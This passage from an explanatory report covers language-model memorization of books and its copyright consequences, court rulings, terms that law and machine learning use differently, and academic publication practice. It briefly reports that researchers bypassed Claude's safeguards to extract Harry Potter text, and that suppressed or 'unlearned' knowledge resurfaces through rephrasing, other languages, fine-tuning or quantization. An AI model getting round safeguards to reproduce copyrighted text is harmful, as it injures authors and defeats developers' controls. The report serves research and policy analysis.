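A test with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. Meta published versions of this model from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version had coverage of up to 92% and produced up to 2,680 words in a row. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the later version, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to between 50% and 80%. The exact percentages have the same weaknesses as before, but the long passages show that training a model to behave as an assistant can hide memorized text without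 removing it.

### The control that would decide it

Cooper points out that repeating the procedure on books published after the models' training data ends would settle the dispute, with the same fine-tuning, summaries, number of outputs and matching rules. A model cannot have memorized a book that did not exist when its developer trained it, so any coverage would come from coincidence, leakage or skill at imitating novels.

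The new books should be by the same authors as the old ones, because some writing is easier to match. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage ranged from under 4% for Annie Proulx's *Close Range* to 15% for Cheryl Strayed's *Wild*. The researchers would also have to remove quotations and any chapters published earlier in magazines.

They could then correct the original figures. Let *c* be the coverage of an older book and *f* the coverage of its newer counterpart. If false matches are equally likely to fall on memorized and unmemorized text, the share of the older book that the model has really memorized is about

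(*c* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

Liu and colleagues found an average *c* of 48.5%. If *f* were 11%, the level they found with unrelated books, the corrected share would be 42%. If *f* were 40%, the corrected share would be only 14%. Cooper accepts that short matches could support a valid total if researchers calibrated them in this way.

Testing 30 new books on GPT-4o would cost about $4,200, at Cooper's estimate of $140 a book. Anyone with enough computing power could also run the control on DeepSeek-V3.1, because its weights are public.

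## Whether a measurement of memorization answers the copyright question

Even if a court accepts a properly controlled test showing that a model has memorized 42% of a novel, it still has to decide whether the developer broke the law. According to Cooper and colleagues, US lawsuits over language models generally raise three issues: whether training was fair use, whether the model itself is a copy of the book, and whether its outputs infringe. Cooper treats market substitution, or whether people could use a copy instead of buying the original, as a separate issue.

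Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without a license. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, so they usually consider whether the copy substitutes for the original.

| Legal question | What a memorization test can contribute |
|---|---|
| Was training on the book fair use? | Little directly, because the developer copied the book to train on it whether or not the model memorized it |
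| Is the model a copy of the book? | How much of the text someone can get back out of the weights |
| Does an output infringe? | How often the model reproduces a passage, and after which prompts |
| Does the output replace the book in the market? | Whether readers could get a usable book, though not whether they would |

### The argument that a model can be a copy

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is stored in stable form by "any method now known or later developed". People must also be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from the object, with a machine if necessary. A Blu-ray disc of a film is a copy, and so is a hard drive that stores the film at lower resolution in another format.

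In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper, a computer scientist, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argue that a model that has memorized a book meets this definition. They say the copying happens during training, so a prompt that makes the model output a long memorized passage only reveals a copy already in the weights.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that such outputs prove copying. He wrote that one could find a *New York Times* article in a toothpick, given precise enough measurements and the right translation into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article would then come from the instructions for measuring and translating, not from the toothpick. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, produced the rest of a *Harry Potter* book from only its first few words, so nearly all of the text came from the model.

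They don't conclude that such a model is illegal. A copy can be fair use, and they think fair use is a better way to protect developers than denying that the model contains a copy.

### The case that weights hold only patterns

In a lawsuit brought by music publishers, Anthropic argued that its model's weights store "statistical correlations" learned from texts, not the texts themselves. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a model that contained only general facts about language would not be a copy of any book.

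Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that a pattern can be general, such as every frame of a certain video format being 3,840 pixels wide, or extremely specific, such as "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. A model that learns enough patterns of the second kind has stored the novel. This also answers the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who describes what models learn as unprotected information about works. His description fits most of what a model learns, but not the passages it has memorized.

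Another scholar, Pamela Samuelson, objects that models generally don't contain recognizable expression. Nobody can read a novel by looking at a model's weights, but the same is true of the bytes of a PDF file. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar objection in 1908, when it ruled that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because they were parts of a machine. Congress brought the rolls under copyright law the next year.

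Nobody can list the works in a model the way a user can list the files on a disk, or point to the weights that hold a particular work. The same prompt may also produce a memorized passage only some of the time, whereas software turns an image file into the same picture every time. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider these differences irrelevant, because the legal definition depends on what people can get out of an object.

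That is persuasive for a book that a model reproduces in full from its first few words. It is harder to apply to *Beloved*, where Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was high only with prompts of 800 tokens from the novel. A user would already need much of the book to get the rest, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the text the user may supply.

### What courts have decided

The Munich Regional Court has accepted the argument twice, in cases brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. In November 2025 the court held that memorizing song lyrics in OpenAI's models can amount to reproduction under copyright law, according to RAUE (2026), GEMA's law firm in the second case. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

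The second ruling, issued on 31 July 2026 and also not final, concerned the music generator Suno and the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement of six songs, including "Daddy Cool". According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), GEMA gave the model only a song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, and used between four and 176 prompts per song. The outputs resembled the originals closely enough for the court to find that two versions of the model contained the songs.

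The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail, and heard academic research on extraction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court seems to have understood the research correctly on the main point. The prompts contained the lyrics but not the melodies, so the melodies in the outputs had to come from the model or from chance. If GEMA had sued over the lyrics, the outputs would have proved little.

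Memorization is a more likely explanation than chance when a model reproduces a whole melody with its harmony and rhythm, but a chance match becomes more likely over 176 attempts. A control would have made the finding stronger. GEMA could have sent the same kinds of prompts, the same number of times, for songs released after the training data ended, and counted how often the model produced the real tune by chance.

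The High Court in London reached a different result in November 2025, in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Part of the case failed because the training took place abroad. The judge also held that a model which doesn't store or reproduce the images is not an infringing copy of them. The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicts this one, but the facts differed. GEMA had outputs that matched particular songs, whereas Getty's case didn't rest on recovering particular photographs from the weights.

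Image models can store pictures, and the Getty ruling does not show otherwise. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe an experiment in which Stable Diffusion returned a nearly identical copy of a training photograph when given the name of the woman in it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

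Bristows notes that the EU's highest court is also due to consider memorization in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the judges.

#### The American rulings

Two US judges ruled in June 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, with significant limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. The judge still ruled that training was fair use because the plaintiffs did not claim that the copies reached users. A better measurement of what the weights contained would therefore not have changed the result, but according to SKW Schwarz, the judge said the outcome would have been different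 if the outputs had infringed.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge accepted expert evidence that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be true because Cooper's team added up short pieces from across the book, and one can infer little about that total from a limit on the length of single passages.

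The *Kadrey* judge was more interested in market dilution, the possibility that AI-written books will flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones. Dilution could weigh against fair use, although the plaintiffs had not shown it. A memorization test barely helps in assessing dilution, because a new romance novel can compete with an old one without repeating any of its sentences.

The Munich court applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and found that all four fair use factors weighed against the company. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody had shown in those cases that outputs closely reproduced the training works. Its reading of US law doesn't bind American judges, who could decide the question themselves in Universal's and Sony's lawsuits against Suno.

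Cooper published the criticism of the five-word measure after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence. A judge would badly misunderstand the paper's figure of 85–90% by reading it as the share of a book that a user could get a model to output in order.

### Why the book-by-book results help neither side cleanly

A developer can hardly claim that its model stores no expression when the model can reproduce *1984*. But the same experiments contradict some plaintiffs' description of language models as giant copying machines. Most of the models had memorized little of most books, including *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

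Cooper and colleagues conclude that this variation also makes memorization claims ill-suited to class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many. US courts generally require class members to share the important legal and factual questions. Whether Llama memorized a book has to be determined separately for each book, and Cooper and colleagues found large differences even among books by Coates. Their conclusion helps AI companies, and the paper discloses that one of its authors, Mark Lemley, has represented some of these companies in copyright cases. The experimental results behind the conclusion are public, however, so anyone can check them.

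Authors can still sue as a class over something that happened to all their books in the same way. The *Bartz* settlement, approved by a court in July 2026, covers about 482,000 books at slightly more than $3,000 each, or about $1.5 billion in total. That class was based on Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, which lawyers could show from lists of files without testing what the model had memorized.

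An author who sues alone over memorization needs a test of one book on one model. The author can afford that test on an open-weight model, but may need a court order to see a closed model's token probabilities.

### Destroying a model

US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models. Section 503 of the Copyright Act, which provides this remedy, lists copies separately from molds, film negatives and other articles used to make copies, so someone could argue that a model is more like a mold than a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a film negative is also a copy, since nobody could escape liability by selling negatives instead of prints. The distinction hardly matters for this remedy, because section 503 covers both.

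Destroying a model would be a drastic remedy if it had memorized a few hundred books among millions of other documents. It would also work badly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume that people have downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a million times, and each download could count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. US law also allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, so infringing 1,000 books could cost a developer $150 million.

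Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, which contain the same kind of copies but stay on the developer's machines. They suggest that legislators might protect models from being declared unlawful copies, but be less generous to developers who made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately including the same book many times in the training data.

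The Munich court chose a narrower remedy, ordering Suno to stop storing the six songs in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. A filter on the outputs would not satisfy the order, because the songs would still be in the weights. Suno can't delete them directly, since nobody knows which weights hold them. It could withdraw the model, buy a license, retrain without the songs or try to make the model unlearn them. Proving that unlearning had worked would be difficult because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something it was trained on.

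### How probable, and who has to ask

Even with a perfect measurement, courts would still have to decide how easily a model must reproduce a passage for it to matter legally. The 0.1% threshold in the book experiments serves only to rule out coincidence. At that probability, one person would need about 1,000 attempts to get the passage, but if a million users each sent the same prompt once, about 1,000 of them would see it. A judge could reasonably conclude either that the passage is nearly inaccessible or that the company regularly delivers it to the public.

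The Suno ruling shows that the answer can depend on which right the plaintiff invokes. If a song appeared once in 176 attempts, the chance per attempt was about 0.6%. That rate was enough for the court to find that the model contained the songs and that Suno had communicated them to the public. It was too low to establish a breach of a separate right, which applies when people can get a work whenever they choose, because a user who needs 176 attempts can't choose when the song appears.

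Courts must also decide how much text matters, and length is a poor guide. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one American court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, and another that refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". Both phrases are far too short to count as extraction in the book experiments.

Responsibility for copying can also depend on the prompts used to produce it. Suno argued that GEMA's repeated prompting had produced the similarities, but the court held the company responsible because the prompts were simple and left the model to determine the music. Cooper and colleagues would also place more responsibility on the developer when simple prompts are enough, and more on the user when it takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. In the tests of commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more of *Harry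 Potter* than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but only after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, while Gemini continued the text when asked. Under Cooper and colleagues' approach, Google could therefore have the weaker defense even though its model reproduced less of the book.

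## Words that mean different things in law, policy and machine learning

People who argue about whether a model's weights are a "copy" know that they disagree about the word, but they may not notice when they disagree about other terms. A lawyer and an engineer can agree that a hiring system must be "robust" and then plan entirely different tests for it, because each uses the word's standard meaning in their own field.

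### Robustness

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies. It gives no metric or pass mark for these requirements, although a breach carries the same maximum fine as breaking the rule on marking AI output.

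Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for several properties. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy on data held back from training, stable results on blurred or noisy images, and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake. It argues that any claim of robustness should specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. An X-ray model might score 94% on ordinary images, 91% on images with added noise and 72% on images from another hospital's scanner. Its developer could truthfully call it robust to noise, but a regulator who took this to mean robust in general might approve a system that is wrong on more than a quarter of the other hospital's images.

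The Act also divides the subject differently. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists errors and faults under robustness and adversarial attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer who tests only adversarial examples and calls the result "robustness" may therefore have no evidence about the faults that the robustness paragraph covers. Lawyers don't all make this distinction either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

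### Systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. The AI Act defines the term as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", according to *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The risk must be able to spread widely, though not necessarily through a chain of failing companies, and it must significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, rights or society.

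The legal term "systemic risk" leaves out some models that a scientist might consider dangerous to society. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But under the Act only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and the Act is ambiguous about whether a protein model qualifies. A biologist and a lawyer who agree about what ESM3 can do could therefore still disagree about whether it poses "systemic risk".

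"High-risk" is a separate category from "systemic risk", not a lower level of it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, while systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk without posing any systemic risk.

### Model and system

Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Engineers often say "model" for the whole product. If a separate filter blocks a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request, the system has refused, even though the model may have answered. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter, so a report that "the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests" could mislead an official deciding whether publishing the weights is safe.

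### Audit and evaluation

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which judges whether the evidence supports a particular claim. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 prompts and reports how often it fails has tested it, but machine learning papers often call any outside test an audit. A legislator who hears "audit" may expect an independent examiner, a published standard and a signed conclusion, as in accounting. A company can exploit the difference by advertising an "audit" in which nobody judged whether the system was fit for use.

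### Open source

Programmers call software open-source if anyone may use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Many people also use the term for any open-weight model. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties if the license allows use, modification and distribution and the provider publishes the weights and certain information about the model. The provider can keep the training data private but, like other providers, must publish a summary of it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

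Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Llama 3.1 license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Under the Commission's guidelines, a restriction based on the number of users disqualifies a license. Llama 3.1 70B was trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the exemption would be available if the license qualified. A developer who relied on the everyday meaning of "open source" might skip paperwork that the law requires.

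### Discrimination

Fairness also has competing definitions within machine learning, as the welfare example showed. A model can satisfy one of them and still look discriminatory under US employment law. Consider a hiring model that selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
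| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 6 |
| Total selected | 52 | 38 |

The model has the same error rates for both groups, so it meets equalized odds, a common machine learning criterion. But under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 38/52, or 0.73.

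A more accurate model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have a lower ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. A model that still selected 80% of the qualified applicants but also selected 23% of the unqualified ones would barely pass.

An engineer might instead lower the cutoff for group B until the model selects four more people, which brings the ratio to 0.81. That would violate equalized odds. It might also be illegal if the groups differ by race or sex, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoff scores for such groups on employment tests.

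An employer whose model fails the four-fifths rule can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap, which here is 1.99 standard deviations, just under the two they often look for. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases like this low priority, but applicants can still sue. The engineer's calculation is useful evidence in such a lawsuit, but a model with equal error rates can still be discriminatory under the law.

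### Erasure and unlearning

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people demand that an organization erase their personal data, with some exceptions. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a machine learning model doesn't store each person's data in a separate row. Researchers have developed "unlearning" partly in response to this problem.

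Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that the word covers methods with very different aims. The paper has 37 authors from machine learning, law and policy. It separates removing the influence of training data from suppressing what a model outputs. Developers can do three different things:

| What the developer does | What can remain |
|---|---|
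| Removes the data and trains a new model without it | The same information from other sources, or the ability to infer it |
| Changes the weights of the existing model | Traces of the data that further training can bring back |
| Leaves the weights alone and filters the outputs | Everything the model learned |

#### Removing the data

Retraining from scratch is the usual standard for unlearning. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to forget. The ideal result is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained on *D* without *F*. Some approximate methods aim to guarantee that, for every set *S* of possible models,

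Pr[*M*′ in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M* in *S*] + δ,

and that the same holds with *M*′ and *M* swapped. *M*′ is the model after unlearning, *M* is a model retrained without *F*, and ε and δ are small numbers that set the permitted difference. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, an outcome with a 1% chance after retraining can have at most about a 1.2% chance after unlearning.

Retraining is rarely practical for a large model. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B on as many chips as Meta used would take about 78 days and cost roughly $62 million at $2 per chip-hour. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Other methods reduce the cost by dividing the data before training, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected part. They don't work on a model trained without that division.

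The developer also has to decide what belongs in *F*. If someone asks the developer to remove photographs of them, the request might cover only portraits, or it might also cover family pictures and street scenes where they appear in the background. Finding all of these photographs would require software, which is imperfect.

Removing data doesn't guarantee that related outputs will disappear. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a model retrained without one patient's records might infer that patient's illness from data about similar people and a few details in the prompt.

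#### Changing the weights and filtering the outputs

Most unlearning methods for generative models try to make unwanted outputs less likely. Some adjust the weights so that the model gives a different answer or refuses, and others put a filter around the model. A filter that blocks a person's address has to contain the address or some way of recognizing it, so the company may need to keep the information it is trying to hide.

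*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) reviews later evidence that suppressed knowledge often survives. Researchers have recovered it by rephrasing the question, switching languages or fine-tuning the model slightly. Even storing the weights in fewer bits can bring it back.

The tests partly explain why such methods look successful. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, compares the altered model with one retrained without the data. Several later studies used its questions but dropped that comparison and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. By that measure, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score perfectly, even though a properly retrained model might still answer some of the questions from the rest of its training data.

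Training data can also give a model a general skill. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If the developer then makes the model refuse those problems, the model may still be better at mathematics than it would have been without the data. In a 2025 study they cite, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of malicious examples that researchers had planted in the training data.

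The same problem limits unlearning as a safety measure. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone can work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry. Deleting a few dangerous documents would not prevent this, and deleting all chemistry would make the model much less useful.

#### What the law requires

Article 17 doesn't specify which of the three acts counts as erasure from a model. The European Data Protection Board (2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators can order a developer that used data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The board also lists unlearning techniques and output filters as measures that can reduce harm to individuals, but doesn't treat them as equivalent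 to erasure.

Hiding information has been enough in another setting, web search. In 2019 the EU's highest court considered people's requests that Google remove search results about them. According to Bogen and colleagues, the court required Google to suppress the results in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

The right method therefore depends on the complaint. A filter does little for someone who objects that a company trained on their medical records without permission. If a chatbot reveals someone's home address to strangers, retraining may not help much when the address also appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues accept that hiding information is often enough when exposure is the only concern, but they would call it suppression. It seems sensible for courts to name the method too, since an order to "train a new model without these files" is much easier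 to check than an order to "unlearn" them.

### Evidence that the fields talk past each other

In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari says that work on governing inference "talks past itself". Computer scientists treat governance as an engineering problem, so they propose tools without saying which rule the tools would support. Policy scholars treat the technology as a black box, so they propose duties without saying how anyone could enforce them. This is one researcher's reading of the literature, and Ansari does not count how many papers fit it.

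*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, and *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) both present Article 17 as a reason why developers need unlearning techniques. Bogen and colleagues had already warned that lawyers were still debating whether and how Article 17 applies to trained models.

Surveys can miss this kind of misunderstanding. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. But people can agree that an audit should define acceptable behavior while having different behavior in mind. A better study would give lawyers and engineers the same legal provisions and test results and ask whether each system complies. It would then compare disagreement between the professions with disagreement within each.

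### Glossaries, standards and people trained in both fields

The first Workshop on Generative AI and Law, in July 2023, brought together computer scientists and legal scholars. Its report called for a common conceptual language, and the organizers published a glossary of technical and legal terms. A glossary works well for words such as "weights" that have one technical meaning a lawyer can look up, but it can't settle what "robust" should mean for a particular medical device. It also helps only if people use it. In September 2026, Cooper, one of the workshop's organizers, noted that people still often use "memorization" and "extraction" interchangeably.

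Standards bodies can go further by specifying tests. But when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks. Copyright also restricts access to standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, separate standards for fields such as medicine, and a repository where developers can add new tests.

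Researchers have started to connect Article 15 with particular methods. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches it with stress tests, checks for changes in the incoming data, and deliberate attacks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns it into questions for developers of hiring systems, such as whether they have looked for EU-approved benchmarks. Such lists help developers remember each category of test, but developers still have to choose the pass mark.

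People trained in both law and computer science, such as Princeton's Peter Henderson, can catch a mismatch in meaning before it gets into a statute or an experiment, but this doesn't remove real disagreements. James Grimmelmann and Pamela Samuelson both helped write the unlearning paper but disagree about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a book, a question the paper leaves aside.

### Why a law may be vague on purpose

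Legislators sometimes choose a vague word because they can't foresee every case. Article 15 covers systems as different as exam graders and medical devices, and no single error rate would suit them all. A precise rule can also become outdated, as the fixed compute thresholds show, and developers can tune a system to pass a published list of tests. A duty to be "as resilient as possible" covers even failures nobody has thought of.

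The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write than vague standards but less to apply. Vague standards are therefore better suited to rare and varied cases than to a question that thousands of companies face in the same form. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's open terms to the established idea in safety law that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Courts and regulators have long applied such tests to factories and machines.

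That defense works only if someone other than the developer eventually decides what the word means. For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance. Until regulators or courts rule on cases, the engineers whose systems have to be "robust" will mostly decide what the word means in practice.

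## Publication, authorship and credit in joint research

Lawyers and computer scientists who do research together have to decide where to publish and whose name comes first. A publication that helps a researcher in one field get a permanent job may do little for a coauthor in the other. Officials often need the findings before either field's usual outlets can publish them.

### Conferences, law reviews and policy reports

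Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The main text of a paper is usually eight or ten pages long, and researchers receive a decision three or four months after the submission deadline. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which covers the social effects of computing, works in a similar way but allows 14 pages plus references, according to its submission instructions.

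Researchers submitted papers for the 2026 FAccT conference by 13 January, according to the organizers' *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Three anonymous reviewers read each paper. Authors saw the first reviews on 20 February and had three days to reply. Some then had three and a half weeks to revise their papers, and the last decisions came on 15 April.

Conference papers are often longer than the page limit because the limit doesn't cover appendices. Cooper and colleagues put most of their results on memorized books in an appendix, and their paper has more than 200 figures. Conferences generally don't require reviewers to read appendices, so reviewers may give little scrutiny to a result that matters in court.

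Law students edit most US law reviews. The *Duke Law & Technology Review*, for example, is student-edited and considers articles as they arrive, according to Stettler's *Call for Submissions*. Authors can usually submit an article to many law reviews at once and may get an acceptance within weeks, but the students then spend months editing it and checking the footnotes. The articles are long and seldom have more than two authors. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's article on data mining and US discrimination law is 62 pages long.

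Policy centers and think tanks decide for themselves what to publish, and their speed varies widely. A count of missing training-data summaries under the AI Act appeared five days after enforcement began. The European Commission's experts started work in September 2024, and their studies came out 13 months later.

| | Machine learning conference | US law review | Policy report |
|---|---|---|---|
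| Typical length | 8–10 pages plus appendices | 40–60 pages or more | From a few pages to over 100 |
| Who decides | Researchers in the field | Law students | The organization that publishes it |
| Time to publication | Three to four months for a decision, then a few more to the conference | Often up to a year after acceptance | Days to a year |
| Authors | Often five or more | Usually one or two | Anywhere from one to dozens |

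Each system catches different mistakes. Law students check whether a cited case supports the sentence that cites it, but few could judge whether a five-word match proves memorization. Conference reviewers could judge that, but they might not notice that a paper misdescribes a court ruling. A policy report may get both kinds of check or neither, depending on whom the organization asks to review it.

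### What counts toward a job

University researchers in the United States usually have about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. Computer science departments look mainly for papers at leading conferences, while law schools look mainly for articles in highly ranked law reviews.

*Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* (Bestavros, Dogan and colleagues, 2022) draws on an April 2020 workshop with 35 experts and follow-up interviews to describe how academic credit affects people who work across the two fields. Most respondents said joint research earned little credit toward tenure, and they advised junior researchers to "stick to a principal lane". A senior computer scientist recommended making sure that one's computer science research would justify tenure by itself. Law professors said they had written traditional articles to get hired and promoted. Some fit joint work into that format,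 while others postponed it until they had tenure.

Even when two researchers both want to collaborate, one may gain more from the project than the other. The respondents noted that it is hard to do cutting-edge work in both fields, so one partner often just advises the other. They suggested starting with a policy paper, which can lead to a larger project. Tenured professors can follow this advice more easily, because a policy paper isn't traditional scholarship.

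In *Calibrating collaboration*, McGregor and Thompson (2025) call the outputs that a field values its "currencies". They interviewed five people from outside computing who had co-written papers on computer security or privacy, including a legal scholar and a journalism professor. They recommend that partners name and balance these currencies to make the collaboration last. For example, a lawyer and an engineer might agree at the start to produce both a conference paper and a law review article.

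Participants in both studies were mostly people whose joint work had succeeded, so the findings can show what the obstacles are but not how many researchers gave up or failed to get tenure because of them. Citations provide some further evidence that the fields are separate. *Bridging Disciplinary Disconnects* reports that very few papers on software that processes legal texts cite law reviews or have an author with a legal background, and that even fewer are cited by legal academics.

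### Signing a paper without endorsing it

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", a 2024 survey, has 33 authors. It states that Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall contributed equally and that the order of their names is random. It also states that, except for Reuel and Bucknall, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all aspects of the paper".

Some arithmetic shows why large groups need such a note. Suppose each author independently agrees with any given claim 99% of the time. The chance that all 33 agree with it is

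0.99^33 ≈ 72%.

In a paper with 100 claims, about 28 would have at least one dissenter. Removing all those claims would make the paper much blander, and settling every dispute could take years.

The note also allows people who disagree about policy to work together. Sara Hooker and Lennart Heim both signed the survey, although in 2024 Hooker called existing compute thresholds shortsighted and Heim defended them. They could agree on which technical questions about compute were open without agreeing on what governments should do. The survey made this easier by taking no position on whether the policies it discusses are desirable.

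The drawback is that readers can't tell who supports what. An official who sees the name of Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, might assume that he backs a particular proposal about chips, but from the note the official can be sure only that Reuel and Bucknall do. Critics do at least know whom to ask, because those two took responsibility for the whole paper.

The EU study of training compute has a broader disclaimer and only four authors. Erben and colleagues write that authorship "does not imply agreement with every claim made in the report", and they make no exception for a lead author. The Commission says the study doesn't necessarily reflect its position, and the editors describe the contents as the authors' opinion. Taken literally, these statements mean the study could contain a claim that nobody endorses.

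The study doesn't identify who wrote which part, which matters because its main text and annex recommend different averages for combining compute estimates. The editors thank the study's reviewers without naming them.

An authorship note would be better if it distinguished agreeing with a paper from being accountable for it. Medical journals commonly require every author to help resolve questions about the accuracy of any part of a paper. People can promise that without agreeing with every sentence. Large groups could also list who wrote each section and let anyone who disagrees add a short statement.

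Cooper and colleagues did part of this for their book study. They report that Cooper conceived the project, wrote the code and ran the experiments, while Mark Lemley and Amy Cyphert led the legal analysis. All three drafted the text, and the other six contributors provided data, computing power, help with the materials or comments. A law school's tenure committee could use this statement to see who did the legal work, which the order of the names would not show.

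### One project, several papers

Cooper and colleagues posted the first version of the book study online as a preprint, before formal review and before the *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling of June 2025. The study appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling at least 15 months later, in October 2026.

The conference paper is mostly about measurement, with two sections on copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026) make the longer legal argument in a separate article of about 40 pages, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, and state that they contributed equally. They predict that under current law, US courts will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a book only if people can easily extract the book from it. They consider this outcome unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law.

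The team has at least one other related paper, *What Copyright Can Learn from Memorization Measurements of Language Models* (2026). Stanford Law School's website lists seven of the nine researchers as authors, with Lemley first instead of Cooper. Splitting a project this way gives each field a publication it recognizes. But a judge who reads only the legal article gets a summary of the experiments, and an engineer who reads only the conference paper may miss most of the case law.

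Other joint works have also taken a while to reach formal publication. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2025), an analysis of how copyright applies to each stage of building and using a model, appeared in a short and a long version.

| Joint work | Authors | First circulated | Formally published |
|---|---|---|---|
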